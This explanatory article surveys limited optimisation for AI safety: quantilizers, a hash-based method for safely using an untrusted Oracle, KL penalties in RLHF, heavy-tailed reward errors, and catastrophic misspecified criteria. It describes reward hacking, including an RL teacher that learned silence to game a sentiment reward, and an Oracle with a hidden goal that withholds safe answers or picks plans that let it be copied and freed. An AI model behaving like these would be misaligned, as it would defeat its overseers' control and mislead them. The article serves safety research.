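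Opinions differ on how practical quantilizers are. One commenter thought that making one from a language model shouldn't be hard, but expected it to perform too poorly to be useful. In the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. These views can be reconciled, because sampling only filters the output of an existing model, whereas training would have to produce a model that chooses this way by itself. The filter also needs more computation at small values of q, where a quantilizer would be most capable.

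### When quantilization gives the best guarantee

Carey divides the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the AI knows, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. He assumes that people demonstrate the task well enough for the implicit reward to average at least −k over their actions. In other words, the demonstrators don't often make the mistakes that designers forget to mention. Carey then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance.

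| Limits on the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its average explicit reward − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never below −c | Maximiser or imitator | Highest explicit reward − c, or the demonstrators' average explicit reward − k |
| None | Imitator | The demonstrators' average explicit reward − k |

Taylor's original result is the first row with c = 0, where the designer may have overlooked harms but no benefits. In the second row, no harm can exceed c, so the designer may as well either accept that risk and maximise, or play safe and imitate.

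The last row is less intuitive, since a quantilizer stays fairly close to the demonstrations. However, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset large hidden harms. Suppose that people take two actions equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look fine. If the harmful action has a slightly higher explicit reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it every time. The average would still be zero if both figures were a million, or any other size, so the possible loss has no limit.

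Quantilization therefore suits tasks where the designer has listed the benefits and most surprises are unpleasant. Rescuing somebody from a fire fits this description quite well, but running a hospital fits it less well because nurses do a lot of good that no manager would think to list. A quantilizer might select against the nurses who do the most of this unlisted good.

Even on a suitable task, imitation may be better. If k is 1 and c is 0, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the possible hidden loss from 1 to 10. The average explicit reward has to rise by more than 9 to make up for this, which happens only if some fairly common actions score far above the average.

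### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard tasks, each with an explicit reward that encourages the wrong behaviour.

| Task | Explicit reward | What the designer wanted | Human demonstrations | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
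| Hopper: control a one-legged robot | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score well without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human attempts with the highest explicit reward. On all three tasks, they did more of what the designer wanted than the reinforcement learning agents trained to maximise the explicit reward.

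The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than an imitator of all the attempts, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

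The theory would have predicted success in Video Pinball, the only one of the three with an upper limit on the implicit reward. The small number of demonstrations may explain some of the disappointment. The best 1% of 380 games is about four games, which isn't much to learn from, whereas the best 1% of the Hopper attempts is 38. Carey notes that his quantilizers had only samples from the reference distribution and only approximated the intended choice among them. He also trained just five copies of each, so small differences could be luck. (The paper is inconsistent about the settings, since the methods section gives 0.125 as the lowest q.)

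The Hopper example shows how quantilization can help without a formal guarantee. Among the human attempts, leaning forward correlated with good performance, so the attempts that leaned the most were also better than average. The maximiser leaned far beyond the point where this works. The quantilizer benefited from the correlation because it stayed within the range where the correlation holds.

### Counting bits of choice

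Some critics think a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser with a limited number of options. An optimiser that can send n bits picks one of 2ⁿ messages, so on this view a quantilizer corresponds to an optimiser limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 for q = 0.000001. If the two are equivalent, quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of restricting an AI's output, which MIRI's researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

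Suppose first that somebody draws a list of actions from the reference distribution, and a perfect optimiser uses its bits to name the best one. A list of 2ⁿ actions includes one from the top 2⁻ⁿ about 63% of the time, and a list eight times as long does so over 99.9% of the time. Naming an action on the longer list takes three more bits, so with those bits the optimiser scores about as well as the quantilizer almost every time.

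If the reference distribution chooses each bit of an n-bit message by coin flip, every message has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore always sends the best message, or another that scores as well, just as an optimiser would.

Both halves are correct about scores, but the second holds only because random messages are the reference distribution. Suppose a four-letter command, which takes about 19 bits, starts a dangerous program, and people type it one time in a trillion. An optimiser with 20 bits will certainly send the command if it scores best. A quantilizer based on human behaviour, with q at one in a million, will send it at most one time in a million. The two have the same number of bits, but only the quantilizer's chance of sending the command is limited by how rarely people type it.

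The critics are right in the first half of their argument. Quantilization is a form of restricted output, because an optimiser that chooses from a list of human actions has nearly the same cap as a quantilizer. The warning that 20 bits is a lot of choice is also fair, since it is not far short of Armstrong's 25 yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future.

### An answer from an optimiser nobody trusts

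A quantilizer is only as safe as the system that carries out the random choice. In *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024), Simon Fischer considers a powerful optimiser, the Oracle, that may have a goal of its own. When a user gives it an objective, the Oracle returns an answer that does impressively well, but it may have picked, from all the answers that do well, one that also serves its own goal.

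Fischer's solution adds a random condition to the request. The user first decides what counts as good enough. Suppose S possible answers meet this standard, and D of them are dangerous. The user then picks a number m and a random hash function, a formula that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. The user accepts only a good-enough answer whose number is 0, and a computer program can check both conditions.

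Each answer has a one-in-m chance of getting the number 0, so the chance that any dangerous answer gets it is at most D/m. About S/m good-enough answers are likely to remain. Fischer uses a family of hash functions that assign numbers to any two answers independently, so the chance that no good-enough answer remains is at most m/S. The value of m must therefore be much larger than D and much smaller than S.

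Suppose 10¹⁸ answers are good enough, a million are dangerous, and the user sets m at 10¹². The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most one in a million, and so is the chance that no answer survives. The Oracle still has about a million answers to choose from. If no dangerous answer meets the conditions, the Oracle can't return one that does, however intelligent it is.

As m approaches S, fewer answers remain and the Oracle has less choice. When only about one is left, the result is nearly a random draw from all the good-enough answers. This approximates a quantilizer with equal weight on every possible answer and q equal to the share that are good enough. Fischer also describes how to weight the answers to match another reference distribution.

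The method assumes that dangerous answers are rare. Fischer argues that an answer is dangerous only if it is highly optimised for the Oracle's hidden goal, and that highly optimised answers are always rare. He also assumes that most answers that meet the user's standard are fine. He is less sure how to choose m, and suggests estimating S from similar problems with known solutions. If the Oracle returns nothing, the user may be tempted to lower m and try again. That could be very dangerous, because the Oracle may be withholding a safe answer until the condition is loose enough to admit a harmful one. Comparing several Oracles would help, unless they all withhold answers for the same reason. One commenter advised users to stop using an Oracle that withholds safe answers in this way.

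### Replies to Fischer

The writer gwern thought dangerous answers would be common. In gwern's example, the Oracle produces a long plan for curing cancer with rented computers. Nobody finds anything suspicious, but the plan omits the step of changing the default password on a database. Strangers copy the Oracle from the database overnight, remove its safety training and share it online. The Oracle didn't need to scheme for this to happen, because computer systems are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them.

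Fischer replied that this is ordinary security against people and accidents, which should be much easier than security against a superintelligence. The user could keep the Oracle off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. gwern answered that people would probably once have said the same about language models, but they connected them to the internet anyway.

gwern also argued that a single bit of choice could be enough if the Oracle used it to pick the less secure of two respectable databases. Another reader objected that the Oracle doesn't get to choose which bit it controls. If two answers remain, it can choose between two complete plans, but it can't take one plan and swap the database. That is correct, but it doesn't help much when the danger is common. If half of all good-enough plans use the insecure database, two surviving plans include at least one of them 75%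 of the time, and ten do so 99.9% of the time. D is then half of S, so no value of m can remove the danger without removing almost everything else. The user would have to put database security into the standard for a good-enough answer.

The Oracle can also choose not to answer, which gives it one bit of influence per question. A reader wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte or less. A kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions, so rationing them would be sensible. Fischer thought the Oracle's influence could be much larger if people let it trick them into asking many different questions or relaxing the condition.

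Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for anything close to a "pivotal act", an action large enough to change humanity's prospects, because most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. The commenter still thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks. Proving a theorem is a promising case, because a program can check the proof and nobody has to carry out a plan, though one reader pointed out that formal proofs aren't pivotal. Fischer calls the method a last resort and would much prefer that nobody ever build an Oracle that needs it.

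## Keeping trained AI models close to a reference model

Companies that train language models often use a looser restraint than a quantilizer. They train the model to give high-scoring responses, but subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of an earlier model.

### The penalty and the policy it produces

Many developers use such a penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a new response. The language model is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a language model may exploit these mistakes if it maximises the score alone. Developers therefore choose a reference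 model, often a version of the language model trained only to imitate good examples, and penalise departures from it.

For a given prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the reference model gives the response y, Q(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

ΣQ(y)r(y) − β × KL(Q‖P), where KL(Q‖P) = ΣQ(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)).

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The penalty weight β determines how much reward the model must gain to justify each nat of divergence. Software usually applies the penalty to each token (a word or part of a word). If the trained model picks a token with a probability of 50% and the reference model gives that token 5%, the penalty is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β.

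At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. So r(y) − β ln(Q(y)/P(y)) must be the same for every response, which gives

Q(y) = P(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula in a similar way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

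An Outcome Pump could produce the same distribution by accepting each response y with probability e^((r(y) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward. A smaller β makes the reset function steeper, as an invented example with three responses shows.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0 | 99% | 98.4% | 39.7% | 0.1% |
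| Good answer | 0.5 | 1% | 1.6% | 59.5% | 31.2% |
| Answer that exploits an error in the reward model | 1 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 0.9% | 68.7% |

The penalty works well at β = 0.1, where good answers become common and the exploit stays rare. Halving β makes the exploit the most common response. Doubling every reward would have the same effect, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

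If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula makes a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. This limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. A fixed penalty with bounded rewards therefore implies an improbability cap, though often a loose one. But the cap applies to the ideal policy, which training only approximates. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, developers can't list every possible response, so the model learns from samples.

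### Why an average limit is weaker than a cap

A developer can cap the KL divergence from the reference model instead of fixing the penalty weight β. The cap applies to an average over everything the model does, so a very improbable event counts only in proportion to how often the model produces it.

Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference model, and training raises it to one half while leaving the relative odds of everything else unchanged. The KL divergence is then

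½ ln(½ / 10⁻⁹) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10.0 − 0.3 = 9.7 nats.

Suppose a reference model gives an outcome a probability of one in a billion. A KL divergence budget of 10 nats would let a trained model raise that probability to about 52%. If training could instead multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e¹⁰ (about 22,026), the limit would be about 2 in 100,000. Any policy within this cap is also within the budget, because the KL divergence is the average of the log-ratios, and the cap keeps each of them at or below 10.

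| Probability under the reference model | Highest probability with a budget of 10 nats | Highest probability with a cap of e¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 76% | 2% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 52% | 2 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 39% | 2 in 100 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4% | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |

The difference is greatest for the events a designer would most want to prevent. A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ would enforce the cap and so bound hidden costs. The budget gives no such bound, because one event can be 100,000 times rarer than another under the reference model and still be almost as likely after training.

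Limiting the KL divergence rules out any output to which the reference model gives zero probability, since even a small chance of that output would make the divergence infinite. Language models usually give every possible token a nonzero probability, so this protection rarely applies.

### Errors with heavy tails

Thomas Kwa, who had argued that only very improbable wishes to the Outcome Pump are unsafe, later examined whether a KL penalty can compensate for a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) divides the reward into a response's true utility and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

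Their main result depends on how often the error is very large. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

To see how, suppose that under the reference model the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises this to one in 10,000, the average reward rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only

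10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.003 nats.

If errors exceed one billion, a probability of one in ten million is enough for the same gain of 100, and the KL divergence from the reference model falls to about 0.000005 nats. If the error instead had a light tail, exceeding x with probability e⁻ˣ, a gain of 100 would require a divergence of about 100 nats.

If the true utility has a light tail, a model with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can't have much more utility than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call huge reward without real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". It applies to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text.

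They also proved a more encouraging result. If utility and error are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the same contrast holds when one selects responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is closer to how an Outcome Pump works.

### Were real reward models heavy-tailed?

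Kwa and colleagues tested a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for Llama's text looked light-tailed, as did Pythia's rewards for random text. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random text were light-tailed.

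Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. (The paper gives the gain as 0.026, which doesn't match its subtraction and suggests a missing minus sign.) Selecting Llama's better responses would raise average reward far more for the same divergence.

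These tests suggest that the two reward models were not vulnerable to this exploit, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The encouraging theorem doesn't fully apply either, because error and utility are probably not independent. Earlier experiments had found that true quality falls when training pushes a small reward model's score too far. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

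The theorem also doesn't show that training would find a catastrophic policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. A bounded reward prevents the problem, and researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, limit each reward to between −1 and 1. But limiting rewards can distort a task in which extreme results matter, because a trading agent, for instance, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

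A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the result, doubted that developers would miss such a policy. To learn it, a model would have to produce some of the extreme responses during training, and rewards that large should be easy to spot. Kwa then changed the post's description of detection from "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods that people can't inspect so easily. The objection seems right for errors in the millions, but less so for a reward that is only slightly too high.

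The post also suggests capping how much more likely any action can become, as a quantilizer does. In the 1/x³ example, a cap of 1,000 would limit the probability of an error above one million to 10⁻¹⁵, leaving almost nothing to gain from such errors.

Researchers at Berkeley have proposed comparing the situations that two policies reach instead of their actions. On a cliff road, for instance, a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn is a small change in a car's actions but can send the car off the cliff. Comparing situations addresses this weakness, but a policy can still exploit a heavy-tailed error in the same way if the comparison uses KL divergence.

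### When the reference model is an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that keeping an AI close to a reference model doesn't keep it close to the people whose text that model learned from. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but a model imitating that person gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

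Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the human behaviour it has seen. Each additional bit of length halves the weight it gives a program. For any program that fits the evidence, another could behave identically until some new event occurs, such as the first email to a particular address, and then maximise reward. The imitator can't rule out the second program, because both programs fit the evidence so far.

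If the second program is 100 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the first one's. An AI that follows the second program after the event therefore has a total KL divergence of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, however long it continues. Maximising reward is a simple instruction, and many new events are simple to describe, so the extra code may be short even if the people would never behave that way.

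More training data helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that the imitator has not yet seen grows with the amount of data more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run in full. Its result is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the AI can work out how to get it. But any careful imitator plausibly faces the same underlying difficulty, because in new circumstances it has to allow for behaviour it has never seen.

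### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played the teacher. Mixtral without further training was also the reference model. The teacher's reward depended on a sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

The experiments first used a fixed penalty, but no suitable weight was found. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. The experiments therefore used a policy that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

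With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to give empty replies, which were scored as neutral, at 0.5. The first few silences used much of the teacher's budget. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so each new one used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy of silence only some of the time.

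In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the untrained model's transcripts beat the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. When the researchers lengthened conversations without increasing the budget, the 10-nat agent was silent as often as in shorter conversations, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. They concluded that developers should monitor total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. Even a small average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

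They also argued that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than the budget implied. An agent with a budget of 10 nats could be silent all the time only if the teacher was silent in at least one in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) reference conversations, and they doubted that real teachers were silent so often. This reasoning is weaker for an agent that is silent only some of the time. By the earlier calculation, an agent that was silent in half its conversations could stay within 10 nats of human behaviour even if human teachers were silent in only one conversation in a billion.

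The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to switch an imitator to a simple, unhelpful pattern. It did not test the claim that reward-maximising strategies are simple to describe. The silent strategy was simple for another reason, and it was annoying rather than dangerous. The sample was also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had not learned well enough.

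### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proposed using a pessimistic imitator as the reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of a person. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

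If the set includes an accurate model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates an action's probability. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. The imitator becomes less likely to ask for help over time. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, though they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible.

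The guarantee is most useful for actions the person would never take, because even a perfect version would not make the budget a cap.

### What developers do now

In May 2025, the LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asked whether such restraints explain why language models seldom behave like an Outcome Pump. Its writer thought absurd solutions like the exploding building had been common among the game-playing systems of the 2010s and had since become rare. The writer reviewed training methods from 1992 to 2024 and noticed that many of the later ones limit how far each update can change a model's behaviour. On this view, a model is unlikely to blow up a building unless similar strategies have already succeeded in its training.

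One objection is that the KL penalty mainly keeps a model's sentences natural and does little to restrain its plans. A model might write well-crafted paragraphs that conclude it should cheat. If the decision to cheat depends on one token with a reference probability of one in 1,000, making that token almost certain adds about 7 nats to the KL divergence, and the paragraphs that follow may add almost nothing.

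The methods in the post also limit two different distances. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, from an "old" model that training software regularly refreshes. A limit on the distance from the old model slows change but doesn't stop it from accumulating. If each of 100 updates multiplies a token's probability by 1.2, that probability can rise from one in 100 million to about 83%.

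In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the most advanced language models used a KL penalty relative to a model that only predicts text. Published KL penalty settings have varied more since then. Several of the projects below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Project | Penalty weight | What the penalty measures distance from |
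|---|---|---|
| ReviewGuard, a model that assists with peer review | 0.1 | A frozen model from the previous training stage |
| open-instruct, an open-source training program | 0.05 | A reference model |
| Target Policy Optimization, models trained from scratch | 0.04 | The model that produced the latest batch of responses |
| DeepTool, a model that reasons with tools | 0 | Nothing |

*ReviewGuard* (2026) keeps the traditional penalty to prevent over-optimisation. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its formula but sets the weight to zero, leaving a limit on the size of each update. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) retains a penalty for stability. Without it, the GRPO models in its tests collapsed when rewards were sparse, and their errors increased as training continued. This penalty doesn't keep a model near a trusted starting point, because its reference moves with the model.

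RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a change in how software sets the weight β. A 2019 controller raised β when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. TRL, a popular training library, later removed its version of this controller, and the program open-instruct now uses a constant β. Under the earlier formula, a constant β with bounded rewards at least implies a cap on each response, whereas a controller would lower β as far as necessary to reach its target.

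*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides the clearest evidence from a developer of leading models. It states that different domains benefit from different strengths of the KL penalty. DeepSeek also ignores some low-scoring responses if the model has changed too much since generating them, which stabilises training but doesn't limit the model's distance from the reference. These reports show that researchers keep, weaken or drop the penalty depending on the task, but they don't establish what OpenAI or Anthropic do with their largest models.

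Moving the reference can also weaken the restraint, even if the penalty's weight stays the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested Reference Resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current model. This gave better results than a penalty that was weaker from the start or one that weakened during training. But if training limits how much more likely an outcome can become than under the current reference, those limits multiply with each reset, as a quantilizer's do over repeated decisions.

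Training may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on examples. They found that a model that learns from its own responses tends towards the solutions to the new task that are closest to its original behaviour, and forgets less of what it knew before.

This tendency makes very strange strategies unlikely, because a model can't learn from a response it never produces. But it doesn't favour honest solutions over exploits. If one response in a million contains a working exploit, a training run with ten million responses will include about ten such responses, and each can make the next more likely.

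### Optimising an imperfect criterion harder

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what can happen when an AI's criterion is almost right and its power to optimise grows without limit. One of its examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the initial probability of each state of the world by e^(k × value), where k is the optimising power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A KL penalty gives the same formula with k = 1/β, so weakening the penalty means optimising harder.

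In a four-state example, an AI controls two railway switches. The trains can both go straight, either one can turn alone, or both can turn and crash.

| State | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, so it would pass a test that allows disagreement about a quarter of them. But it prefers the crash to every other state. As k increases, a crash becomes almost certain unless its initial probability is zero.

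Suppose a crash initially has a probability of one in a million and the other states are equally likely. The Boltzmann formula then gives these results.

| Optimising power k | Equivalent β | Probability of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No optimisation | 1 in a million | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7 in a million | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 in 2,200 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.84 |
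| 150 | 0.007 | 91% | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

More optimisation improves the railway up to k = 50, but by k = 150 the railway is far worse than with no optimisation.

Cross and colleagues call a criterion catastrophic if human value always approaches its minimum as optimising power increases, whatever the initial probabilities and the type of optimiser. They rate states from 0 to 1. Their result applies to a world with N states if people don't value all the states equally and none has a value of exactly 1. A catastrophic criterion can then pass the test whenever the test allows disagreement about at least one state, which is a rate of 1/N. For the railway, that rate is 1/4. With 20 switches, there are more than a million configurations, so a rate of one in a million would be enough.

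The test can be less strict if people consider some states perfect. Suppose people give 100 of 1,000 states a value of 1 and use at least three different values in total. A fully catastrophic criterion then assigns the wrong value to at least 101 states: all 100 perfect ones, plus a terrible one that gets the top score. Any test that allows fewer than 101 errors excludes this criterion, though a less extreme error may still lead the AI to do serious damage.

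In a world that varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Adding a very narrow spike to the human criterion at the worst state produces a new criterion that differs noticeably from the original only very close to that state. Random checks are unlikely to find the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will move towards it.

An AI may still go wrong even if its objective includes everything that people care about. For example, a restaurant AI's objective might include both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, as its owners want. If the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the AI may spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

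These theorems prove that catastrophic criteria exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues concede that the narrow spike isn't natural, and they expect most natural criteria that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. One could try to estimate the risk by assuming that training favours simple criteria, but the estimate would depend heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

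*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, mentions a stricter condition that excludes the worst cases. If the AI's value for every state is within 0.05 of the human value, the state it rates highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best state by human standards. The railway AI would fail this test because it is wrong by 1 about the crash. However, the researchers doubt that anyone could guarantee this accuracy for every state, since a small local change can break the condition.

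Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers. On the railway, a cap of 1,000 would keep the probability of a crash to at most one in 1,000, even if the AI's criterion was wrong. The cap would still let the trains go straight nearly every time, because going straight was already common.
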